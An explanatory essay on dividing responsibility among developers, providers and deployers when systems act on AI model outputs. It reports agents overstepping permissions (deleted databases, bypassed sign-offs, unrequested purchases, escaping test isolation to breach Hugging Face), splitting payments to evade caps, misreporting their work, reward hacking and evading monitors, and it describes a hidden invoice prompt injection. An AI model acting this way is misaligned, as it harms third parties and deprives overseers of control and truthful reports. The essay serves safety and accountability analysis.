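# Responsibility for harm when trusted systems act on AI model outputs

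## The path from a model's output to a harm

An AI model takes an input and returns an *output*, such as a paragraph of text, a block of code, a score, or a request to run another program. An output causes harm only when a reader believes it or when a person or system with authority acts on it. For example, payment software may send money to the wrong account, a clerk may approve a bill for goods that never arrived, or a benefits office may stop a family's allowance. It is hard to work out who is responsible because several organisations are usually involved. One may have trained the model, another built a product on it, and a third given that product access to a bank account, and the person harmed may have dealt with none of them.

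An *action* is a change in the world that a person or a program makes because of an output, such as a payment, a deletion or a refusal of benefits. The line between output and action is hard to see in finished products. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Developers also add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead and interact with the world. When such a system sends an email, the model produces only text that requests one, and ordinary software reads the request and sends the email. An *agent* is a model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out a series of actions.

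The software that does the sending is a *trusted system*, a term from computer security. Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure would break the security policy, the rules about who may do what. The core of an operating system is trusted because it controls access to every file, even though engineers routinely find serious bugs in operating systems. A component is *trustworthy* if it deserves to be relied on and somebody has evidence for that from testing, an audit or, rarely, a mathematical proof about the code. People and institutions can also be trusted systems in the security sense. A finance clerk whose approval releases a payment is one, and so is an agency whose refusal takes effect the same day, because nobody else checks their acts first.

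A company that connects a chatbot to its payment account with no check in between makes the chatbot trusted without making it more accurate. It can also make a weak component less trusted, without improving it, by adding a check after it.

### Harm from content and harm from action

Some harm comes from content alone, when a reader takes in something false or damaging. Other harm comes from an action that a person or a program takes based on the content. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, and three of its cases show how much the difference matters to the people involved. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced declarations of love to a journalist for two hours, but the journalist could have ended the exchange by closing the window. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company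 Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and he found out afterwards. The same year, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, running with an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours, affecting customers who had never used Kiro.

In a smaller case, Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, went from answering to acting within a single request. A journalist asked it to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. A wrong answer would have led to a wasted trip at most, but Operator bought a dozen eggs on his card for about 31 dollars.

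Content harm is not always the milder kind. One persona chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address to meet at; he died trying to get there. The boundary between the two kinds of harm is also sometimes unclear. The support agent of Cursor, a maker of coding software, answered customers under the name "Sam" and attributed a login bug to a company policy that did not exist. It only wrote text, but the text went out through the company's own support channel, customers read it as an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A 440,000-dollar Australian report likewise carried the authority of its author, the consultancy Deloitte, and its invented research and quotations were discovered only after publication.

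Wang and colleagues sort incidents by autonomy, meaning how much the system does between the points at which a person takes part. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. These categories only partly match the distinction between content and action. "Sam" counts as high autonomy although it only wrote replies, while an Alexa speaker that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee counts as low. Their main finding is that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends on the system's configuration as well as the model, so the same model can fail in different ways on the same task. They base this on a qualitative comparison of incidents that the press happened to cover. They did not run one model under two configurations, and they draw no conclusions about how often each kind of failure occurs.

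### An invented example: the invoice assistant

The following example uses an invented company to keep the model fixed while everything else changes. The company receives 20,000 supplier invoices a year. An assistant built on a language model reads each one, identifies the supplier, amount and bank account, and proposes a payment. It gets 0.1% of them wrong, or 20 a year, and a wrong payment costs 4,000 euros on average, so 80,000 euros a year are at stake.

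The company can set the assistant to draft payments for a clerk to approve, to pay small sums itself and draft the rest, or to pay anything. The model makes the same 20 errors under every setting. If the assistant only drafts, the company loses money on the errors that the clerk misses. If it can pay anything, the company loses money on all 20 unless a bank or an honest recipient catches them. If it can pay only small sums, the loss also depends on how the errors vary in size. With a limit of 1,000 euros and 20 errors of 4,000 euros each, the assistant drafts them all for the clerk. If nineteen are worth 500 euros each and one is worth 70,500, the average is still 4,000, but the assistant pays nineteen unchecked, for a total of 9,500 euros, and drafts only the largest for the clerk.

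A scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, gives names to such settings:

- With no action autonomy, a system makes recommendations and a human decides whether to act on them.
- With low autonomy, it proposes an action and proceeds only if a human approves.
- With medium autonomy, it acts unless a human steps in.
- With high autonomy, it acts with no human involved.

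The drafting assistant has low autonomy. The assistant that can pay anything has high autonomy, or medium if a treasurer can watch the outgoing queue and halt a payment. An assistant with a payment limit has two degrees of autonomy, depending on the invoice, which makes the product as a whole awkward to label. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a scheme for recording agent failures, avoids this problem by coding the authority a system exercised in the event rather than the maximum its maker advertises. It classes the Replit deletion as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task the user had delegated.

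Four layers lie between a misread invoice and lost money, and each offers a different place to stop it.

The *model* layer produces the output. Here a smudged 1,400 becomes 14,000.

The *permissions* layer consists of the actions that the system's credentials and settings allow. If an assistant can read invoices but can't access the bank account, the error remains text on a screen. Wide permissions also create the risk of a confused deputy, a program that an outsider, such as a dishonest supplier, tricks into misusing its authority.

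The *workflow* layer covers who sees the output before it takes effect, how long they have to review it, and whether they can refuse it in practice. For example, a clerk is better able to check a draft with the original invoice open beside it than with only a list of totals and an approve button.

The *institution* layer covers what the organisation takes the output to be. If the accounts department treats the assistant's entry as proof of payment, it will tell an unpaid supplier who complains that the matter is closed, and the error remains uncorrected.

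The layers don't form a neat sequence in practice, because the institution chose the permissions and designed the clerk's job. A failure that appears at the approval step may stem from a budget decision made a year earlier.

### The parties

Each layer has people and organisations behind it. The table gives the six roles and who would hold them in the invoice example.

| Party | What it does | In the invoice example |
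|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and supplies it | An AI company |
| System provider | Builds a product on the model by adding tools, instructions and interfaces | A firm that sells accounting software |
| Deployer | Puts the system to work under its own authority | The company that receives the invoices |
| User | Gives the system its tasks or handles its outputs | The accounts clerk |
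| Infrastructure supplier | Runs the computers and services on which the system depends | A cloud host and the company's bank |
| Affected person | Bears the consequences, often without having used the system | A supplier who goes unpaid |

One organisation can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it both trains a model and sells ChatGPT. The names for the roles also vary between texts. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" roughly as the table does, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use it for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use, and call the bank or agency that runs it the user. Even when the terms are fixed, people can disagree about how to apply them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, divide everyone into AI actors, who provide or deploy a system, and AI subjects, who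 suffer the harm. They found that one incident database listed hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as its deployers, alongside Meta, and they reassigned the roles using the underlying reports.

The roles matter because each party knows and controls different things. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them. Firms in the middle customise the model for the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. The organisation that runs the system understands its own use best but may not know about faults that others found earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that giving every duty to one party would make it liable for matters beyond its knowledge and control, though they would still hold the regulated organisation primarily responsible.

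Others look for a single point of responsibility. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides an agent into the coordinating software, the language model and the tools. It places responsibility for the service mainly on the coordinating software, as a stand-in for whoever designed it, because that is where the system accepts a recommendation and starts a tool. In the invoice example, this would make the system provider mainly responsible. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators hold the deployer responsible instead, and practitioners reply that a deployer can find it hard to oversee every agent it runs.

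### Four senses of responsibility

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classification of the word's senses by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, as does much of the literature.

*Causal responsibility* means having been a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By this test, a misread figure, a permission to pay and an inattentive clerk can all be causes of the same harm.

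A person is *morally responsible* for a harm when it is fair to blame them for it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) traces two conditions for this back to Aristotle: the person acted freely, and they knew enough about what they were doing. When a harm occurs and nobody seems to meet both conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

*What's my role?* (2024) describes legal liability as including having to pay compensation, obey a legal order or face punishment. Liability can arise without moral fault. Under strict liability, a party pays even if it took care, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for what an employee did.

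The *duty to explain and correct* falls on whoever must tell the affected person what happened, put it right and change the system. Hart's scheme has no separate heading for it. Porter and colleagues treat duties of this kind as part of a role, while the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, lists the duty to do something about a harm under role and being answerable for it under moral responsibility. It deserves a place of its own because a blameless party may hold it, and because organisations don't reliably volunteer explanations. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, the companies had reported 33 themselves. (The filings exist to inform investors, so some companies may have explained themselves elsewhere.)

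An AI system can be responsible only in the causal sense, though Porter and colleagues accept that it can also have tasks. No legal system treats it as a person, and in their view it can't be a moral agent because it can't choose to act otherwise. Institutions can hold legal and moral duties. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) illustrates the practical consequence by comparing an AI system with a scientist who has access to a shared supercomputer. The scientist takes care partly because a mistake could affect her future, whereas after an AI system's mistake, the people around the system investigate and change the deployment.

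In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, causal, moral and legal responsibility did not all fall on the same parties. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the debt recovery that followed did them serious, lasting damage. The scoring system and the staff who acted on its scores were causally responsible. Moral responsibility is harder to place. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. Even if that was true of the staff who handled individual files, it does little to excuse the managers who relied on a model they didn't understand, and how much blame they deserve depends on what each of them knew. Legal responsibility fell on the authority as an institution.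 The Dutch data protection regulator dismissed its argument and held that an organisation takes on regulatory responsibility when it deploys a decision-making system and uses its output. European data protection law also obliged the authority to show that it had complied. A parliamentary committee published its own account of the affair in December 2020, under the title "Unprecedented Injustice".

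## What the model contributes to the harm

The invoice assistant misreads 0.1% of invoices regardless of what the company allows it to do, so the developer can reduce the number of errors and the company can reduce what each one costs. For other harms, the developer's part is harder to separate from the company's. Suppose a dishonest supplier sends an invoice for goods it never delivered. The assistant reads every figure correctly and proposes the payment. A better model would have proposed it too, because nothing on the invoice shows whether the goods arrived.

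### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a general argument on such cases in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as ordinary work emails often do. The malicious content is in the file, which the person requesting the email never shows to the model. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

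Whether an output does harm depends on how somebody uses it. A person who means harm can hide the intended use from the model, so no amount of training lets it refuse all the harmful requests and accept the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in disinformation, where a user can request an accurate summary of some news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where outputs take effect, such as in email scanners for phishing.

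If safety were a property of models, a company would be responsible for harm only when its model's safety guarantees failed. Without that rule, Narayanan and Kapoor call the question of responsibility "extremely messy". They think developers are morally obliged to bear some of the cost of harmful uses because developers profit from the good ones, but they saw no legal tool that would make developers do so.

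Despite its broad title, the argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies "less strongly" to accidents. They set aside harm from relying on wrong legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. A misread invoice is close to that case. They also want models to refuse content that is harmful whoever receives it, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. A developer can still block all nude images, because users lose far less from that than from blocking all emails. On this corrected view, a model that lacks context can still have a safeguard, but a cruder one, and the developer has to decide whether it is worth the lost uses.

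The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some interventions make sense at the model and others at the system or its place of use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded much of this, but O'Keefe's version is more useful for assigning responsibility because he asks who is best placed to intervene in a given case.

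*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the traditional method of safety engineering "downstream". Engineers consider a product in its place of use, list the hazards there and trace each one back to the faults that could cause it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it can apply to frail residents. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff approach. Developers of general-purpose models do "upstream" safety work when they test a model's abilities and safeguards before anyone has settled how it will be used.

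McDermid and colleagues want to join the two in a single safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. The developer would write one module about the model, and whoever builds the wider system would rely on it in another module about local hazards. For the invoice assistant, the developer could report that the model drops digits on poor scans, but only the company knows how many of its scans are poor and what a dropped digit costs. The developer would be at fault if it failed to test or report, and the company if it ignored the report. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable method for translating a model's general weaknesses into the hazards of a particular workplace.

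### Dispositions

Agents add a kind of harm that the phishing example leaves out. When OpenAI described its safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, it distinguished misuse by malicious people from unauthorised actions by the model itself. The argument about missing context applies well to misuse but often badly to unauthorised actions.

Suppose the invoice assistant may pay sums of up to 1,000 euros and receives a genuine invoice for 4,000. One model drafts the payment for the clerk. Another splits the amount into five payments of 800 euros, sends them, and reports that it settled the invoice in the normal way. The limit was in its instructions, so it had the context it needed. The two models differ in *disposition*, the tendency to behave a certain way across many situations. For an agent, the dispositions that matter most include staying within the task, stopping when blocked, and reporting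 its actions honestly.

Developers can measure how often a model behaves in ways that could contribute to harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tests, without the outer safeguards that normally surround them. In a test that starts just after an automated reviewer has refused a command, Sol retried the command or tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. When the obstacle was a warning or a denial of access in the work environment, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Sol also gave misleading accounts of its coding work four times as often as Astra. When its search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra did.

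OpenAI built the two tests of blocked actions after Astra's training ended, so it can't have trained the model on them. But it chose the tests, and it sells both models. It also made the cases hard on purpose, so the percentages are a poor measure of how often either model misbehaves in ordinary use.

A comparison closer to ordinary use drew on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, had each model produce that step, and used a monitoring model to flag serious misbehaviour. Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34, though conditions differed slightly because each model ran with its own standing instructions. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual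 actions. A model's poor disposition can therefore undo limits that someone else set at the permissions layer.

OpenAI's most useful result for dividing responsibility comes from simulated office work, where it varied both the model and its instructions. The tasks contain ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. In half the tests, the agent also received a "confirmation policy", written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before buying something. The table shows the share of runs that ended in unintended harm, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase.

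| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

With Sol and no policy as the starting point, switching to the better model first removes 15.4 percentage points of harm, and adding the policy then removes another 0.4. If the policy comes first, it removes 10.8 points and the better model removes another 5.0. The model's share of the total improvement is therefore almost all of it or less than a third, depending on the order, because the two measures prevent many of the same failures.

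Unauthorised transactions show this most sharply. They occurred in 38.0% of Sol's runs without the policy. Changing only the model brought the rate down to 6.8%, and adding only the policy brought it down to 7.4%. The developer and whoever writes the agent's instructions could each have prevented about four-fifths of these failures without the other's help, so neither can point to the other as the only party who could have acted. (The policy works only if the model follows it, so the developer has some part in both figures.)

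### The same test with a different model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse than older models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, although OpenAI's own tests favour the newer model. AISI gave agents a difficult cybersecurity exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. It counted how often an agent completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install, against targets outside the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Other language models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk.

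All three models faced the same evaluation. AISI had switched off Astra's classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, but Help Net Security doesn't report the setting for the two older models. The runs also differed because Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received the reply. Some of Astra's higher rate may therefore come from a message that a human supervisor would have worded differently.

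Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Sol's 6.3% may leave out runs in which it tried and failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated network, in which Astra reached its assigned goal in every completed run and Sol in none. But AISI also found that Astra had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two models.

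The biggest doubt is whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is fake, the result is much weaker evidence about real deployments. AISI has been running follow-up experiments on this. It also notes that in earlier incidents, models from another developer wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting out of scope, so a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation offers little reassurance.

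AISI also tested the same model, Astra, with different instructions. In the pre-release results that OpenAI published, which use a different count from the 29.2%, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. Instructions that ruled it out more explicitly reduced this to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

A version of Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context applies here, because the model lacked a clear boundary that whoever wrote the task could have supplied. Deployers therefore have good reason to write careful instructions, and they bear some responsibility when they don't. But no deployer can list everything an agent must leave alone, and a person hired for the same exercise would know without being told not to attack strangers' software. How a model behaves when its instructions don't cover a situation depends largely on its training,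 which the developer controls.

These tests also show that a model's obedience varies by situation, so a developer can't certify a single level of it. Astra did better than Sol when something blocked its way and worse when a route seemed to be open. The Decoder reports that in AISI's separate count of cheating on cybersecurity tests, five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of its runs but never completed a supply-chain attack in the later simulation. A good result on one test supports claims about similar situations, but not much more.

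AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals don't account for how many runs each model had, but the models' surroundings alone can't easily explain why one model took so many of the actions.

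The programmer Simon Willison found the episode "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the classifiers. The agents also had no explicit instructions about how they could use the open internet, which AISI itself identified as a possible cause, according to OpenAI. Willison's objection explains why harm was possible, but not why 112 of the 122 runs passed without any such action.

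### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the tests. The agents had permission to attack the exercise targets inside an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main model was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's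 production servers and took full control of at least one machine.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which deals mostly with 7 to 13 July, describes agents coordinating an attack over several days using a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned.

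Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, with some caution. On this reading, the agents attacked only to score well on the assigned test. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in ways the designers didn't intend (Small, 2026).

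Several of the failures were in containment and in how OpenAI ran the tests. The isolation had weaknesses, and agents that should have worked alone could reach one another. Internet Info Agency's *OpenAI Releases Report on Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that one of the tasks was impossible to solve, which gave agents a reason to look elsewhere. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and the company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

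The model contributed to the harm because the agents, after finding a way out, used it against a company that had nothing to do with their task, which a weak barrier doesn't explain. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) as of security. The plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

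OpenAI later tested whether its models would repeat this behaviour by planting a shortcut outside the assigned target in the hardest ExploitGym problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard exercises.

OpenAI was the developer, system provider and deployer, so what it owes Hugging Face does not depend on how the failures are divided between the model and its containment. That division only determines which of OpenAI's teams had to change what.

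In four incidents at Anthropic, responsibility came closer to being split between companies. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July 2026, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the targets as simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that reading and now blames misalignment as well as the misconfiguration.

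It changed its mind partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and added clues. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs of a real internet became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often once the clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack. Both incidents involved the misconfiguration, but Opus 4.7's behaviour depended far more on what it had been told, so clearer instructions might have been enough to stop it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

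Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The harm needed both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. Anthropic nevertheless holds that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail", which makes the developer responsible for the model's good behaviour even when someone else made the first mistake.

There is also an engineering reason for that standard. McDermid and colleagues warn of common mode failures, in which safeguards that look separate fail in the same way at the same time. Anthropic checked whether new monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's other safeguards, including live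 blocking monitors, did catch such behaviour. A deployer that relies on a monitor of this kind has less protection than the number of its safeguards suggests.

OpenAI applied a similar standard in 2026 when it suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the reason was the kind of behaviour that AISI had found in Astra, which attacked targets outside its assigned test. OpenAI could have released the model and advised customers to restrict what it could reach. By withholding it, the company treated keeping the model within scope as the developer's job, at least for a model this capable. This business decision doesn't settle whether a court would call such a model defective, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that scope is purely a matter for customers.

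OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the model came with stricter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and an extra security review for customers who want wider access. Those measures deal with misuse, so a customer can't infer from them whether the model will keep to its task.

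## Permissions: what the system is allowed to do

A customer who can't be sure that a model will keep to its task can still limit what the model is able to reach. In the invoice example, the company sets that limit when it connects the assistant to its bank account. From then on, a payment goes through five steps:

1. The model returns a tool request, a short piece of structured text that names a tool ("pay") and gives a supplier, an account number and an amount.
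2. Ordinary software, written by the system provider, splits the text into its parts and checks that it has the expected form.
3. The software attaches a credential, such as a secret key that the bank issued to the company.
4. The bank's computer checks that the key is valid and that its holder may pay from this account.
5. The bank sends the money.

No step checks the reason for the payment. The model processes the invoice but has no authority over the account, and the bank, which has that authority, never sees the invoice. The bank receives the same valid key whether the amount came from a genuine bill, a misreading or a sentence that a fraudster hid in an attachment.

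The second step is therefore the company's best chance to compare the request with its own records. The software could refuse any payment to an account that isn't on file for that supplier, or for more than the order amount. Security engineers use the term "improper output handling" for software passing a model's output to another program without suitable checks. In the worst case, the software runs the model's text as a command, and a bad output can then do anything the software can do.

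Telling the model what not to do is no substitute for such a check. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* opens with an engineer whose coding agent twice sent code to a shared repository without asking, although a file it read at the start of every session forbade this in capital letters. The engineer had given the agent permission to send code, and nothing in the software enforced the written rule. The engineer took the blame for setting it up this way.

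### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on behalf of the wrong person long before language models existed. In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a case on a commercial computer that many customers shared. Customers could use a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form that a computer can run, and choose a file where it would write debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to the system directory where it kept statistics, and that directory held the billing records. One customer told the compiler to write the debugging information to the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the change and the compiler overwrote the bills.

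Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It was a deputy because it acted for the customer with its own authority, and confused because it used permission meant for keeping statistics to carry out an unrelated request. The file name the customer supplied didn't show whether the customer could write to that file, and the operating system checked the compiler's permissions rather than the customer's. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*, meaning that a program's permissions apply to everything it does, no matter who asked for it.

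A *capability* closes this gap by combining the name of a thing with the permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would give the compiler a file that was already open for writing. A customer who can't open the billing file for writing couldn't give it to the compiler.

An AI model that reads untrusted text while its software holds credentials can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose a dishonest supplier writes on an invoice, in tiny white type, that its bank details have changed and that payment must go to a new account today. This is a prompt injection, text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. If the model follows it, the software uses the company's credentials to make a payment that the supplier requested but had no access to make itself.

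A misread 1,400 differs from an injection because nobody outside the company steered the assistant. The company can estimate how many such ordinary errors to expect. The number of injections depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, so the company can infer little about that risk from a low error rate in normal use.

Prompt injection is also harder to fix than the flaw in Hardy's compiler. The compiler received the file name separately from its own code, so a programmer could add a check on the name. A language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes instructions and data fundamentally indistinguishable, and that prompt injection is therefore a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug. Models do refuse many injections,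 including all those that one of the paper's researchers tried, but this tendency to refuse doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse the next one.

Capabilities help because they work even when the model is misled. For each approved order, the accounting software could issue the assistant a single-use right to pay the supplier's registered account, up to the amount of the order. The hidden line might still mislead the model, but the assistant would have no right to pay the new account. This works well for invoices because the company knows in advance which account to pay and the most it should pay. It is much harder for tasks like "find out why the server is slow and fix it", where nobody knows at the start which files the agent will need.

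### Least privilege and the payment cap

The rule of least privilege is that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software vulnerabilities, lists "excessive agency" among ten common weaknesses in applications built on language models. The term covers systems with more power to act than their work requires.

Applying the rule to the invoice assistant can greatly reduce the company's losses. With unlimited payment rights, the company can expect to lose the full 80,000 euros a year on the model's 20 errors. Suppose the company instead lets the assistant pay invoices of up to 500 euros automatically and sends larger ones to the clerk. The developer has changed nothing, so the model still makes 20 errors. But even if all of them fell under the cap, the assistant could pay out at most 20 × 500 = 10,000 euros on them without review, an eighth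 of the original loss.

The remaining loss of at least 70,000 euros now depends on the clerk. If the clerk approves every draft, the company still loses 80,000 euros, so the cap guarantees a limit only on losses from errors that nobody reviews.

The 10,000-euro ceiling also assumes 20 accidental errors. A dishonest supplier who learns of the cap could send a hundred false invoices for 499 euros each and collect 49,900 euros without the clerk seeing any of them. An agent that splits a large payment into small ones would also defeat the cap. The company can address both problems by also limiting how much any one supplier can receive without review. With a limit of 1,000 euros a month, the dishonest supplier would collect 998 euros before the third invoice went to the clerk.

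The deployer is the natural party to set these limits, because the developer doesn't know how large the company's invoices are. But the system provider decides whether the product has a setting for them.

Least privilege applies to the credentials in an agent's software project as well as to the agent's own. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* describes a 2025 case in which a malicious prompt injection was found in an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Amazon's cloud division traced it to an "inappropriately scoped" token, a credential with the wrong range of permissions, in the extension's software project. The developers who installed the extension had no part in setting up that credential.

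### Does whoever grants the authority answer for the action?

The payment cap suggests that whoever accepts an output and gives it authority is responsible for what follows. Mark Burgess defends a version of this rule in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the premise that an independent party can make promises only about its own behaviour, so a provider can offer something but can't make anyone take it. Burgess compares this to throwing a ball, where the catcher decides whether to catch it. He calls the result the Downstream Principle, because the party furthest along the chain always makes the final choice.

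Burgess holds the agent's software mainly responsible for the service. Under the principle, the model's supplier is also responsible for accepting a prompt, and the tool is responsible for letting a request through. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. Burgess adds that terms and conditions usually make the user responsible for safe use and the provider responsible only for serious bugs.

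The strength of this view is that it identifies someone who could have prevented the harm without understanding the model. The company can cap payments at 500 euros even if it doesn't know why the assistant misreads smudged digits.

However, several parties can be responsible under the principle, and it does little to rank them. For instance, the bank also accepted the payment request and could have refused it. Burgess accepts that much depends on whether an agent's builders promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise, and that evidence of negligent policies could shift the blame. He also accepts that in a complex system, a decision may not be traceable to any particular person. These concessions mean that the earlier parties, whom the principle seemed to leave out, could be responsible after all.

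The rule is also less fair when the person accepting a permission had little real choice, which is often the case. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a person's files, messages and other tools. According to Shapira and colleagues, when someone installs it on a personal computer, it has access by default to all the files, credentials and services on that machine. An owner who never changes the settings has technically granted all of this, but the people who chose the default had more influence over the outcome. If a product instead asks before every action by default and a customer turns that off, the customer has plainly taken on the risk.

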